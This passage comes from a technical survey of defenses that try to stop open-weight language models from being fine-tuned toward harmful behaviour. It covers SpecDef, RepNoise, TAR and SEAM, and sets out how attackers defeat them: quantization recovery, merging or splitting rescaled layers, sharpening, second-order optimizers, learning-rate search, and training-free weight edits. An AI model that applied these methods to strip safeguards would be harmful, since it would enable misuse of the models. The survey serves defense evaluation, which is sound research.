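and all weights in a bucket round to the same value. If unlearning moves a weight by $\delta < \Delta$, and the weight is equally likely to start anywhere in its bucket, it stays there with probability $1 - \delta/\Delta$. Suppose that weights range from −0.1 to 0.1 and unlearning moves each by 0.0005. With 8 bits, 36% of the weights round to the same value as before unlearning. With 4 bits, 96% do. The attacker gets back something close to a rounded copy of the undefended sibling without ever having had access to it.

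One remedy is to make larger changes during unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* found that a higher learning rate helped prevent recovery after quantization but could reduce the model's general performance. *KUDA* (2026), an unlearning method that pushes activations away from their original values, remained effective when the model was quantized to 8 or 4 bits, although the 4-bit model lost some general ability. Methods that alter activations therefore do not always fail under quantization.

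RepNoise could be vulnerable to quantization, since Rosati and colleagues trained it on Llama-2 at a low learning rate for a single pass, which may have changed most weights only slightly. Raising the rate might not fix this, because doubling it increased harmfulness after the largest attack from 0.12 to 0.74. On a larger Llama-2 and several Qwen models, a rate 50 times the original worked best, so those versions may be safer from rounding. Quantizing a RepNoise model and scoring its answers would take little computation, but there seems to be no published result.

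## Undoing defenses that rescale weights

None of the defenses so far came with a proof of how much training an attacker would need to undo it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to supply one in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They study convergence-rate control, which means changing a model before release so that gradient descent needs more steps to converge. The team, which includes several of the designers of RepNoise, built a new defense called SpecDef (spectral deformation) and then showed mathematically how an attacker who knows about it can undo it.

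### Why high curvature forces small steps

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Take a model with two parameters and

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10{,}000\,x^2 + y^2\right)$$

Each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1 - 10{,}000\eta$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta$. If the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds 0.0002, $x$ overshoots zero by more each step and training diverges. At $\eta = 0.0001$, $x$ reaches zero in one step, but $y$ shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 46,000 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. One sharp direction therefore slows training in all the others by limiting the learning rate.

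The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a model's loss with respect to its weights, describes the loss's curvature. A matrix stretches space along perpendicular axes, and its singular values are the stretch factors. For example, a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 triples lengths along one axis and preserves them along the other. The Hessian's largest singular value, $\sigma_1(H)$, is the curvature in the sharpest direction. The smoothness constant $L$, which limits how quickly the gradient can change anywhere, is at least $\sigma_1(H)$.

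Rosati and colleagues take two standard results from optimization theory. For ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/L$, the number of steps $T$ that brings the length of the gradient below $\epsilon$ is

$$T \ge \frac{\left(L\,\|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|\right)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta^*$ a point where the gradient is zero. For Nesterov's method, a faster variant, on a bowl-shaped loss, the number that brings the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum is

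$$T \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

If $L$ grows by a factor of 10,000, the first figure grows by a factor of 100 million and the second by about 100.

The paper presents both as lower bounds on the attacker's effort, but its derivations show only that this many steps are enough, not that fewer would fail. In the two-parameter example, an attacker who cared only about $x$ would finish in one step despite the high curvature. The argument that training is slower therefore rests mainly on the instability of large steps and on experiments.

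### Three ways to slow an attacker

Rosati and colleagues consider three routes to slower training and reject two.

The first is to release the model at a bad local minimum, a point where the harmful loss is high but every small step makes it higher. Theory suggests that such points are rare in deep networks, and finding one is computationally intractable. An attacker could also escape the minimum by adding noise to the training steps.

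The second is to increase the distance $\|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|$ between the released weights and a harmful model. They reject it because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and because methods that raise the harmful loss to increase the distance have not worked. This reasoning is less conclusive, because the closeness is a property of ordinary pretrained models and a defender might change it. SEAM's unlearning term does something similar, and it probably contributed to SEAM's resistance.

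The paper also dismisses noisy gradients, citing the attacks by Athalye and colleagues, and a flatter loss surface, because flatness allows larger learning rates. That leaves higher curvature. However, Booster and BECON both rely on flatness, and the paper later concedes that a more selective kind of flatness may give some resistance.

### How SpecDef works

A network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so the weights of one layer affect the curvature for others. If a network has three single-number layers and outputs $cba$, the second derivative with respect to $a$ and $c$ is $b$. Increasing $b$ makes the loss sharper for anyone who trains the other two. Rosati and colleagues extend this to matrices. If some block of the Hessian is a product $ABC$, with $B$ a weight matrix, then

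$$\sigma_1(H) \ge q\, s_A\, s_C\, \sigma_1(B)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_C$ are singular values of $A$ and $C$, and $q$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the three matrices' main directions line up. If the directions are perpendicular, $q$ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. In tests on tiny networks, raising one layer's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the average curvature from 1.47 to 580.

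Increasing a layer's weights on its own would change the model's answers. SpecDef cancels the change with an extra layer:

1. Choose a weight matrix and decompose it as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values.
2. Multiply the largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$. Call the new values $\tilde\Sigma$ and the scaled layer $\tilde W = U\tilde\Sigma V^\top$.
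3. Insert a compensating layer, $C = U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top$, directly after it.

The two layers multiply to $C\tilde W = U\Sigma V^\top = W$, so the outputs stay the same. For example, if $W$ has singular values 3 and 1 and $\alpha$ is 10,000, the scaled layer has singular values 30,000 and 1, and the compensating layer has 1/10,000 and 1. Changing the compensating layer by 0.001 in the wrong direction can then move the output by 30.

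SpecDef requires no training, and treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds. In most language-model experiments, SpecDef scaled the top 25 singular values of five randomly chosen matrices. Even with $\alpha$ at one billion, scores on four general tests changed by at most one percentage point.

The added sharpness affects only training that changes the scaled layer or its compensating layer. If an attacker freezes both, their product remains $W$, and every other layer has the same gradients and curvature as before the defense. The appendix's proof that SpecDef increases curvature doesn't account for this, because it uses the Hessian block for the layers on either side of the pair, where the scaling cancels out. The block for the compensating layer and an earlier layer does grow, and it is the one measured in the paper's tests on tiny networks. A Llama model with 8 billion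 weights has more than 200 large matrices, so freezing five pairs would leave almost everything trainable. The paper's adaptive attacks don't include freezing the pairs.

### Results against ordinary training

In the main test, Rosati and colleagues used a Llama model with 8 billion weights, after an unlearning method called ELM had removed its hazardous biology knowledge. They trained it on 1,020 multiple-choice questions about that knowledge and tested it on 255 others, with three runs at each of five learning rates. A run ended after 510 steps, or earlier if accuracy passed 60% or perplexity doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They counted a doubling as a success for the defense because it meant the attacker had broken the model.

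Without SpecDef, the attack passed 60% accuracy in an average of 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, every run diverged within about 20 steps, and average accuracy was at most 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

SpecDef did less well against harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails. With the same $\alpha$, at least one of the three runs at each of the four lower learning rates passed 60% harmfulness within 20 steps without doubling perplexity. The undefended model needed 63 to 293 steps on average at those rates. The classifier sometimes labels broken text as harmful, so these runs may not have produced useful models, but they are not clear successes for the defense either. The researchers acknowledge that modest scaling can speed up training because it enlarges the gradients without yet making training unstable. With $\alpha$ at one million, all runs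 diverged and average harmfulness stayed below 5%.

They chose the learning rates from the range in which the undefended model trains well. SpecDef is meant to force attackers below that range, so smaller rates and longer runs would have been a harder test. They tried smaller rates only on an image generator from which an earlier method had removed Van Gogh's style. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, SpecDef gave no measurable protection at the two lowest rates, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$. With $\alpha = 1{,}000{,}000$, it gave measurable protection at every rate, although at higher rates the attacked model produced only black images.

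### Curvature-aware optimizers

Some optimizers estimate curvature and take shorter steps in sharp directions. They are a natural attack on SpecDef because they don't need one small learning rate for the whole model. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the Hessian's diagonal, which describes how each weight's gradient responds to changes in that weight alone. Muon sets the singular values of each weight matrix's update to 1, so no direction dominates.

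Rosati and colleagues repeated the biology test with each optimizer at three learning rates. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, at the learning rate that gave the highest value.

| Optimizer | Without SpecDef | $\alpha = 1{,}000$ | $\alpha = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 61 | 62 | 50 |
| AdaHessian | 66 | 47 | 23 |
| Sophia | 63 | 25 | Not reported |

With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, models trained with Muon relearned the material in an average of 140 steps, compared with 316 without SpecDef. The defense may therefore have helped the attacker, though results varied widely between runs. At $\alpha = 100{,}000$, every Muon run diverged.

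To find out why these optimizers failed, the researchers trained a network small enough to compute its entire Hessian. Most of the new curvature was off the diagonal, in interactions between different weights, but Sophia and AdaHessian use only the diagonal. The researchers also tried optimizers that use more of the Hessian. With KFAC, adding SpecDef lowered accuracy on a two-way classification task from 84% to 62%. Newton's method scored 62% with and without SpecDef, so that result provides little evidence about the defense.

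The paper's abstract describes the slowing of these second-order methods as provable, but the claim in the appendix is weaker. Such methods depend on how quickly the Hessian changes, and according to the appendix, larger singular values allow this rate to increase but don't guarantee it.

### Earlier defenses at several learning rates

Rosati and colleagues ran the same relearning attack on publicly released models protected by earlier methods. One of these methods, GradDiff, raises the loss on hazardous text while lowering it on ordinary text. Another, NPO-SAM, combines NPO with the flat-region training used in SAM-unlearning. The table shows the average number of steps before a run ended, with the final percent accuracy in parentheses.

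| Model | Accuracy at release | $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2 | 93 (60.7) | 30 (65.1) | 10 (60.9) |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 (60.7) | 33 (63.5) | 20 (67.1) |
| Circuit breakers | 25.1 | 300 (59.5) | 33 (60.9) | 23 (64.3) |
| RMU | 25.9 | 510 (55.8) | 40 (62.5) | 23 (65.1) |
| NPO | 28.2 | 510 (50.6) | 66 (61.3) | 46 (63.1) |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 510 (46.8) | 40 (62.9) | 33 (65.0) |
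| NPO-SAM | 27.5 | 510 (45.6) | 73 (60.5) | 63 (65.1) |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | 510 (44.4) | 223 (57.4) | 50 (62.4) |
| TAR | 29.0 | 510 (30.7) | 126 (60.9) | 66 (61.8) |
| ELM with SpecDef, $\alpha = 10{,}000$ | 20.4 | 10 (19.5), diverged | 10 (17.1), diverged | 10 (19.5), diverged |

At the lowest learning rate, six of the eight earlier methods lasted all 510 steps, while the undefended model passed 60% in 93 steps. A tester who used only that rate would have concluded that those six methods work. At the highest rate, none of the eight lasted more than 66 steps on average. RepNoise followed the same pattern against harmful fine-tuning. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, its harmfulness was only 10% after 2,597 steps, but at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ it reached 65% in 63 steps.

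A search over learning rates was enough to cause these failures, without a defense-aware attack. SpecDef's last row is harder to compare with the others because this test didn't exploit a much simpler weakness in SpecDef.

### Merging the layers

The scaled and compensating layers have no activation function between them, so an attacker can multiply them together and recover $W$, up to rounding error. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that this makes SpecDef insecure. The attack takes one matrix multiplication per treated layer, requires no data or training, and makes the model smaller. The locality argument does not establish whether an attacker can find a way around a defense, but here the attacker can calculate one directly.

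*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, compared such a lock to digital rights management, which anti-circumvention law protects. Under such a law, even a weak lock could matter, because removing it might be illegal. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so honest users would have the same reason as attackers to merge the layers.

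### Theorems 7 and 8

A defender might hide the scaling better, so that an attacker can't undo it simply by merging two layers. Rosati and colleagues didn't try to build such a version because they believe a more general attack would defeat it too.

Theorem 7 shows that a change that preserves a feed-forward network's outputs can raise $\sigma_1(H)$ above any chosen level only if it changes the weight matrices. In such a network, weight matrices alternate with activation functions that act on each number separately. The theorem assumes that the activation functions do not noticeably enlarge differences between inputs, that their first two derivatives are similarly limited, and that the data has bounded size. The data and activation functions therefore contribute only limited factors to the Hessian, so unlimited curvature can come only from the weights. The authors argue that the result extends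 to transformers, because attention and normalization are also limited in practice.

Theorem 8 shows that an attacker can reduce large weights in the same kind of network by adding linear layers. If $M$ is the largest singular value among the network's $n$ weight matrices, adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers can reduce that maximum to $M^{1/k}$.

To see why, split a matrix into two factors with largest singular values $r$ and $M/r$. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $r = \sqrt{M}$. With $k$ factors, each gets $M^{1/k}$. The attacker finds them by decomposing the matrix and sharing its singular values equally among the factors. For $M = 10{,}000$:

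| $k$ | Largest singular value | Layers added per treated layer | Layers added for five treated layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 15 |

The defender gains little by scaling more. Squaring $M$ from 10,000 to 100 million only doubles the $k$ needed to get down to 10, from 4 to 8.

Theorem 8 limits the singular values of each matrix, but it doesn't prove that training becomes fast again. For example, the scaled layer could be the single number 10,000 and the compensating layer 1/10,000. Splitting 10,000 into 100 times 100 makes each factor smaller, but a change in the compensating layer still passes through both factors and has 10,000 times its original effect. The sharpest curvature therefore remains unless the attacker also freezes or merges the compensating layer. Merging still defeats SpecDef despite this gap in the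 proof.

### Testing the attack

In the experiments, splitting layers restored training. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to one layer of the unlearned Llama model and attacked the model at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The table shows steps, with final accuracy (%) in parentheses.

| Layers added | No scaling | $\alpha = 10^5$ | $\alpha = 10^6$ | $\alpha = 10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
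| 0 | 80 (61) | 10 (16), diverged | 10 (15), diverged | 10 (18), diverged |
| 1 | 80 (62) | 130 (62) | 10 (21), diverged | 10 (17), diverged |
| 2 | 30 (64) | 80 (61) | 100 (60) | 10 (17), diverged |
| 3 | 80 (61) | 30 (61) | 30 (61) | 30 (61) |

Training diverged whenever $\alpha^{1/k}$ was 1,000 or more and recovered whenever it was 316 or less, which fits a single threshold between those values. When $\alpha$ increased from $10^5$ to $10^9$, the attacker needed only two more layers.

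The attack took more resources when SpecDef was applied to the whole model. Without SpecDef, ten steps of harmful fine-tuning were enough to raise the harmfulness of SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million weights, above 70%. Applying SpecDef to all its layers increased its size to 876 million weights. Undoing SpecDef by splitting layers then required enlarging the model by a further factor of about 4 for $\alpha = 10^5$, 6 for $10^6$ and 10 for $10^7$. Moderate singular values in many layers multiply together, so each layer needs more splitting than it would alone.

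The paper reports that the largest of these attacks increases the model's size to 4.99 billion weights, memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Size and memory use both end at 5.7 times their starting values, which is closer to the sixfold case than the tenfold one. In either case, the attack fits on an ordinary graphics card. A similar increase for a model with 70 billion weights would put the attack out of reach of many attackers, but they could merge the layers instead.

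### Sharpening earlier defenses

Rosati and colleagues also checked whether earlier defenses work by unintentionally raising curvature. They found almost no difference between the singular values of the defended models' weight matrices and those of the base model, and no matrix in the defended models had a singular value noticeably above 15. These defenses therefore don't raise singular values as SpecDef does, and splitting layers would not undo them.

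They suggest that the defenses instead create flat directions specifically for the hazardous data, by aligning the model's activations with small singular values. An attacker could then undo the effect by sharpening the loss. To test this, they used SpecDef as an attack, multiplying singular values in 20 layers by just 10. The table shows steps and final accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
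|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100 (60.8) | 20 (63.1) |
| RepNoise | 510 (45.9) | 26 (63.0) |
| RMU | 510 (57.3) | 23 (61.8) |
| NPO-SAM | 510 (41.2) | 70 (61.0) |
| GradDiff | 510 (40.9) | 196 (60.9) |
| TAR | 510 (30.2) | 70 (51.0), some runs diverged |

The attack worked well, but it also made the undefended model learn five times as fast. Raising the learning rate has much the same effect. In the earlier relearning table, a fivefold increase cut relearning from 510 steps to 40 for RepNoise and from 93 to 30 for the undefended model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the defended model learned slowly because the defense created flat directions or because the learning rate was too low to begin with.

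Sophia was also effective. At its lowest learning rate, it brought all six defended models tested above 60% in an average of 36 to 86 steps, compared with 26 for the undefended model. AdaHessian did well against most of the defended models, but every run against TAR diverged. Muon was usually slow, even on the undefended model. An evaluator who tests only with AdamW may therefore overestimate how well a defense works.

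### How far the theorems reach

Rosati and colleagues conclude from Theorem 7 and their rejection of the other routes that splitting layers works against any method that maximizes the training time needed for harmful goals. This goes further than their proofs. Theorem 7 rules out other sources of unlimited curvature, but activation functions or data could still add a limited amount, and a defense needs only enough delay to exceed the attacker's budget. They reject bad minima and greater distance based on earlier research and plausibility, without proving that no defender can use them.

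The paper's analysis of earlier defenses also contradicts the broad claim. Those defenses slow training at low learning rates without enlarging singular values, and the appendix states that the framework does not rule them out as a class. SEAM and the other self-destruction defenses have a different aim, and the theorems do not show whether they achieve it.

The result is strongest for defenses that rewrite the same function with different weights. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion more simply in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*. An attacker can multiply two adjacent linear layers, decompose the product and divide its singular values evenly between two new layers. The outcome doesn't depend on how the defender factored the original. They also trained a small image classifier with 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates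 to try to find sharp but equivalent weights. No run succeeded, although such weights exist. A defender may therefore have to choose between rescalings that are easy to reverse and better-hidden ones that are hard to find, but one small network is limited evidence for that.

Choi's *Secret Coordinates* explores rescalings that depend on a secret key and are meant to make edits easier for people who hold the key. Its proof covers one type of edit in a two-layer linear model.

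Sakamoto and colleagues propose DLR-Lock, a defense that avoids Theorem 8 by increasing the resources each training step needs instead of the number of steps. It replaces the feed-forward part of each transformer layer with a deep stack of thin layers trained to imitate it, using about the same number of weights. A user who only runs the model can discard each thin layer's output once the next layer has used it, but training has to keep those outputs in memory to compute gradients. If the model's internal vectors have $d$ entries and the thin layers have rank $r$, the resources needed for ordinary fine-tuning grow at least in proportion to $d/r$. This estimate assumes that the stored outputs take up most of the memory and that the attacker needs the same amount of data as before.

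DLR-Lock leaves no oversized singular values to split, and adding layers would only use more memory. Sakamoto and colleagues tested attackers who froze parts of the model, used LoRA, or trained ordinary layers to imitate the thin ones, and report that none of these methods made fine-tuning efficient again. DLR-Lock also makes harmless fine-tuning less efficient, and an attacker who recovered an ordinary model could share it, so others could fine-tune it without having to undo the defense themselves.

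## When a defense-aware attack is strong enough

If an attack leaves a defended model both harmful and capable, the defense has failed at that budget. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because a strong defense and a weak attack can produce the same low harmfulness score. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, showed how easily researchers can confuse the two. They repeated the published tests of RepNoise and TAR on the designers' released models, changing only small details.

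### Small changes that overturned two results

The original test code for RepNoise always presented the harmful examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues switched on random shuffling and ran each attack five times. At the two highest of the three learning rates RepNoise's designers used, the most successful of the five attacks made the defended model almost as harmful as undefended Llama-2. With shuffling off, Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores, so the designers had reported their results correctly, but for only one ordering of the data.

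The TAR paper reported that two attacks on its biosecurity model failed completely and that a third brought the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions back to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

In the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) similarly found that the same attack on TAR could succeed or fail depending on the initialization (the random starting conditions). Zhang calls this a critical risk, since an attacker needs only one success.

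The training software also affected the results. Both design teams had written their own training code. When Qi and colleagues ran the same attacks with a widely used public trainer and nominally the same settings, the attacks became more reliable, and RepNoise was as vulnerable as the undefended model. The programs differed in details such as which tokens counted toward the loss.

Changing the learning-rate schedule had a similar effect on TAR. One attack by TAR's designers raised the learning rate for 30 steps and then held it constant, and it sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues raised the rate for 100 steps and then lowered it gradually, the attack succeeded consistently.

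In tests of the first released version of TAR, much of the supposedly missing knowledge turned up without any attack. The model scored about 25%, the same as guessing, when the questions were in the benchmark's plain format and its answers were judged by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. It scored above 45% when the same questions were in its usual chat format and the answers were taken from its full replies. TAR's designers found biology texts in the data meant to preserve ordinary knowledge and later released a second version. That version did not have this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

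### Six requirements

These failures suggest that an attack's failure counts in a defense's favor only if the attack targets whatever actually protects the model, which may not be what the designers describe. TAR trains a model to stay uncertain about hazardous text after a simulated attack. But when Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and gradient during real attacks, they saw enormous gradients in the first few steps, along with a jump in the loss. They suspect that these gradients push the weights so far that the model breaks. In response, they designed the 100-step learning-rate warmup, which kept the early steps small, and the loss then fell smoothly toward zero.

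Training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers. Training TAR on the texts that had been used to preserve its ordinary knowledge largely restored its biosecurity accuracy. The RepNoise and TAR papers both describe their methods as removing or unlearning harmful information, but if the information were gone, training on data that lacks it shouldn't bring it back.

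An attack must also work on an undefended reference. For defenses that suppress knowledge, an undefended model already has the knowledge and scores well without an attack. A model with an ordinary unlearning safeguard is a more informative reference, because the attack has something to restore. The attacks used to test TAR broke all four of the other safeguards that served as references.

Testers should tune the attack separately for each defense. A defense changes the loss surface, so the settings that work best on the undefended model may work poorly on the defended one. SideStepper, which used the same settings everywhere, did worse than older attacks in two cases. Hossain and colleagues instead ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, using software that chooses new settings based on earlier results. The undefended reference needs a search of the same size, or the defended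 model may look weaker merely because the tester tried more settings on it.

Repetition matters because an attacker can run an attack many times and keep the best model. If one run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

An attack that works one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten runs. Five failures in a row are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work, because at the usual 95% confidence level they are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. Twenty failures lower that limit to 14%, but an attack with a 14% success rate still has a 78% chance of working at least once in ten runs.

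Averages can hide an attack's most successful runs. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked VAA on Qwen3 with SideStepper, the share of harmful answers rose by an average of 0.239 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.285, so at least one run must have raised it by 0.40 or more. Averages over different attacks can mislead in the same way. With TAR, for example, 20 of the 28 attacks that Qi and colleagues counted were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology texts. They recommend emphasizing the worst case.

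The tester should increase the attack budget until a larger one stops helping or exceeds what the threat model allows. A short plateau isn't enough reason to stop, since harmful training on TAR could stall for about 500 steps before making progress. The tester should also test the effects of more training steps and more data separately. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports that extra training steps on a data set of fixed size did not easily break PATCHER, but that result doesn't cover an attacker who also collects more data.

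Hossain and colleagues show that testing against an attack with a limited budget can make a defense look much stronger than it is. They designed a weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, then tuned Booster's settings against it. On Qwen3-8B, this tuning reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. At full strength, the attack still raised harmfulness to at least 0.82.

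An attack's success should depend on both harm and capability, and the capability test must be broad enough to reveal a broken model. TAR's second version scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, because it often produced nonsense. Its MMLU score fell only moderately, from 65.7% to 55.0%.

The capability threshold also needs a sensible baseline. Hossain and colleagues measure their 10% limit from the defended model's accuracy before the attack. But two defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, had already reduced the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro to between 7% and 9%. Most questions on that test have ten options, so these scores are no better than guessing. An attack on such a model can stay within the limit and still give the attacker nothing useful. Comparing the attacked model with the undefended one would avoid this problem.

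### What designers' own tests leave out

Three sets of tests by defense designers meet some of the requirements and miss others.

| Requirement | TAR: 26 attacks | SEAM: added capability term | PATCHER: adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets the mechanism | Partly: includes LoRA and an unsimulated learning rate | Yes | Yes: changes the order, learning rate, data and loss |
| Works on a reference | Yes: on other safeguards | Yes | Mostly: two attacks were too weak |
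| Tuned for the defense | No: fixed list of settings | Partly: several weights, one learning rate | No: one change at a time |
| Repeated | Three seeds | 20 runs of the plain attack | Five runs of the default attack |
| Budget increased until it stops helping | No: 500 steps | No: 250 steps | Partly: more steps on the same data |
| Joint success condition | No: safety score only | Yes, with a low bar for accuracy | Not at high learning rates: no capability figures |

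None of the three fully meets the requirements on tuning and budget. Meeting either requirement takes a lot of compute, with no obvious point at which to stop. Designers can stop when their attack fails and publish that result, while outside testers have a reason to continue. For SEAM, harmfulness was still rising at the largest capability weight its designers tried.

In an outside comparison, Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under five defenses and measured the share of harmful prompts on which the attack succeeded.

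| Defense | Attack success after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.6 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 |
| SEAM | 73.4 |
| Booster | 71.8 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 |
| TAR | 50.4 |

SEAM lowered the success rate by only about 3 percentage points, which contradicts the original finding that it keeps harmfulness low, at least for this model and attack. The comparison measures only harmful answers, so the attacked model may still have lost much of its capability.

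### Whether a standard attack can settle the question

For image defenses, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues propose a common test for fine-tuning defenses. They require a test to use at least the joint objective to count as adaptive, and they treat results against harmful-only training as best-case estimates.

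They argue that fine-tuning attackers have more in common with one another than attackers of image classifiers do. All of them want a model that is both harmful and useful, so their objective already includes a capability loss term. Defenders must also preserve capability, or their models would be worthless, so the attacker always has a useful signal to follow.

This is a good reason to require the test, but not to treat it as sufficient. The joint objective doesn't specify the learning rate, the order of the data or which weights to train, and each of these has determined whether some attack succeeded. A standard test also becomes less informative once designers know it. A look-ahead defense could simulate training on the joint objective and then pass the test without resisting any other attack. The two positions are compatible if the joint objective is only a minimum, because a tester can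 start with it and then design an attack for the particular defense.

TamperBench instead covers a broad range of 21 open-weight models and nine attacks. The attacks include full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful or harmless data, training that combines harmful data with prompts designed to bypass refusals, and an attack that disturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights. For each model, Hossain and colleagues report the attack settings that cause the most harm without exceeding the limit on lost capability.

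At least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on each of the 21 models, five of which were versions of Llama-3 with published defenses. TAR lowered the worst-case score from the undefended model's 0.88 to 0.76, but it had already reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 45% to 18%. CRL, which disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content, had a worst-case score of 0.87.

They then trained seven defenses themselves on three models, using the designers' default settings. Under malicious attacks, average harmfulness with Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD stayed within 0.04 of its level without a defense on two of the models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but early tests on larger ones gave similar results. LoRA attacks raised harmfulness to 0.86 on a model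 with 32 billion weights and 0.93 on one with 70 billion.

None of TamperBench's nine attacks uses knowledge of a particular defense. The 40 trials search for good settings, but they can't reveal that a defense depends on, say, an extra layer that an attacker could merge away. TamperBench is therefore better at exposing weak defenses than at confirming that a defense is strong.

| Test | What failure of the defense shows | What survival of the defense shows |
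|---|---|---|
| TamperBench | Standard attacks are enough to break it | Nine attacks did not break it within 40 trials each |
| Joint objective | It doesn't stop an attacker who protects capability | This objective did not break it at the settings tested |
| Attack designed for the defense | At least one way around it exists | The testers did not find a way around it |

Surviving the test in the last row is stronger evidence for a defense when the testers are more skilled and try harder, so this test is the hardest to standardize and takes the most work to repeat. It makes sense to begin with a broad standard test and design new attacks only for defenses that pass it. If a common attack already breaks a defense, a tailored attack adds little beyond an explanation of why the defense fails.

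Most developers don't report even the standard tests. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They warn that without common tests, developers may have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. They also note that testing every possible attack would take too much compute, so a common test can't cover them all.

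### How large a budget to test

A tester has to stop somewhere. TAR's designers drew the line at attackers who could train their own model from scratch, but attackers may have cheaper alternatives. They might download an undefended model of similar ability, or use distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. If $B$ is the most an attacker can spend and $C$ is the cost of the cheapest alternative, the tests need to cover budgets up to

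$$\min(B, C)$$

$C$ is close to zero when an equally capable undefended model is free to download, as with Llama-2. It may be large for a model that is more capable than any undefended one. If distilling a comparable model would cost \$100,000 and the attacker has that much to spend, a test that spent \$100 on fine-tuning would have covered only a thousandth of the relevant budget.

Attackers could also use distillation to avoid the defended weights. They could train an undefended model on the defended model's harmless answers to copy its general ability, then fine-tune that copy on harmful data. A trap in the original weights might not carry over, because the copy has its own weights. But the attacker would need another source for any harmful expertise that the defended model lacks or refuses to give.

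Developers can make useful claims about a defense without covering every attack budget. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to certifying safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a language model would name the permitted methods and the number of steps, examples and trials.

Some claims have moved in this direction. The 2024 preprint by Tamirisa and colleagues describes TAR as resisting thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the abstract of the published version gives the figure as hundreds. *SGT* (2026) trains a model to keep its internal features close to those produced by a safety prompt. It reports that this significantly increases the amount of data an attacker needs, a claim others can measure and dispute.

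### Attacks that need no training

A defense can live up to a carefully stated claim about fine-tuning and still leave the model easy to misuse in other ways. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM with two methods that involve no gradient training, one that edits the weights directly and one that works through the input. They report that the methods raised attack success from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the set of harmful prompts.

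Before the weight edit, TAR already gave harmful answers to 29% of the prompts in one set, and the edit raised this only to 33%. The highest figures also come from a generous count, in which one success among up to 96 variants of the edit was enough.

Kuo and colleagues checked how much this search over variants mattered. Against SEAM on one set of prompts, a variant chosen at random succeeded 4% of the time, trying all 96 succeeded on 73% of prompts, and a single variant selected on separate trial prompts succeeded on 58%. An attacker needs some search to find a good edit but can then use one edited model for all prompts. The model remained capable after the selected edit, which reduced SEAM's MMLU accuracy only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

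These results refute the claim that resisting fine-tuning prevents misuse, but not the weaker claim that a model resists a certain amount of harmful fine-tuning. If the model already has harmful knowledge and only refuses to share it, an attacker may be able to remove the refusals without teaching the model anything. Developers who claim to prevent misuse therefore have to test the methods that need the fewest resources as well as the most powerful ones.

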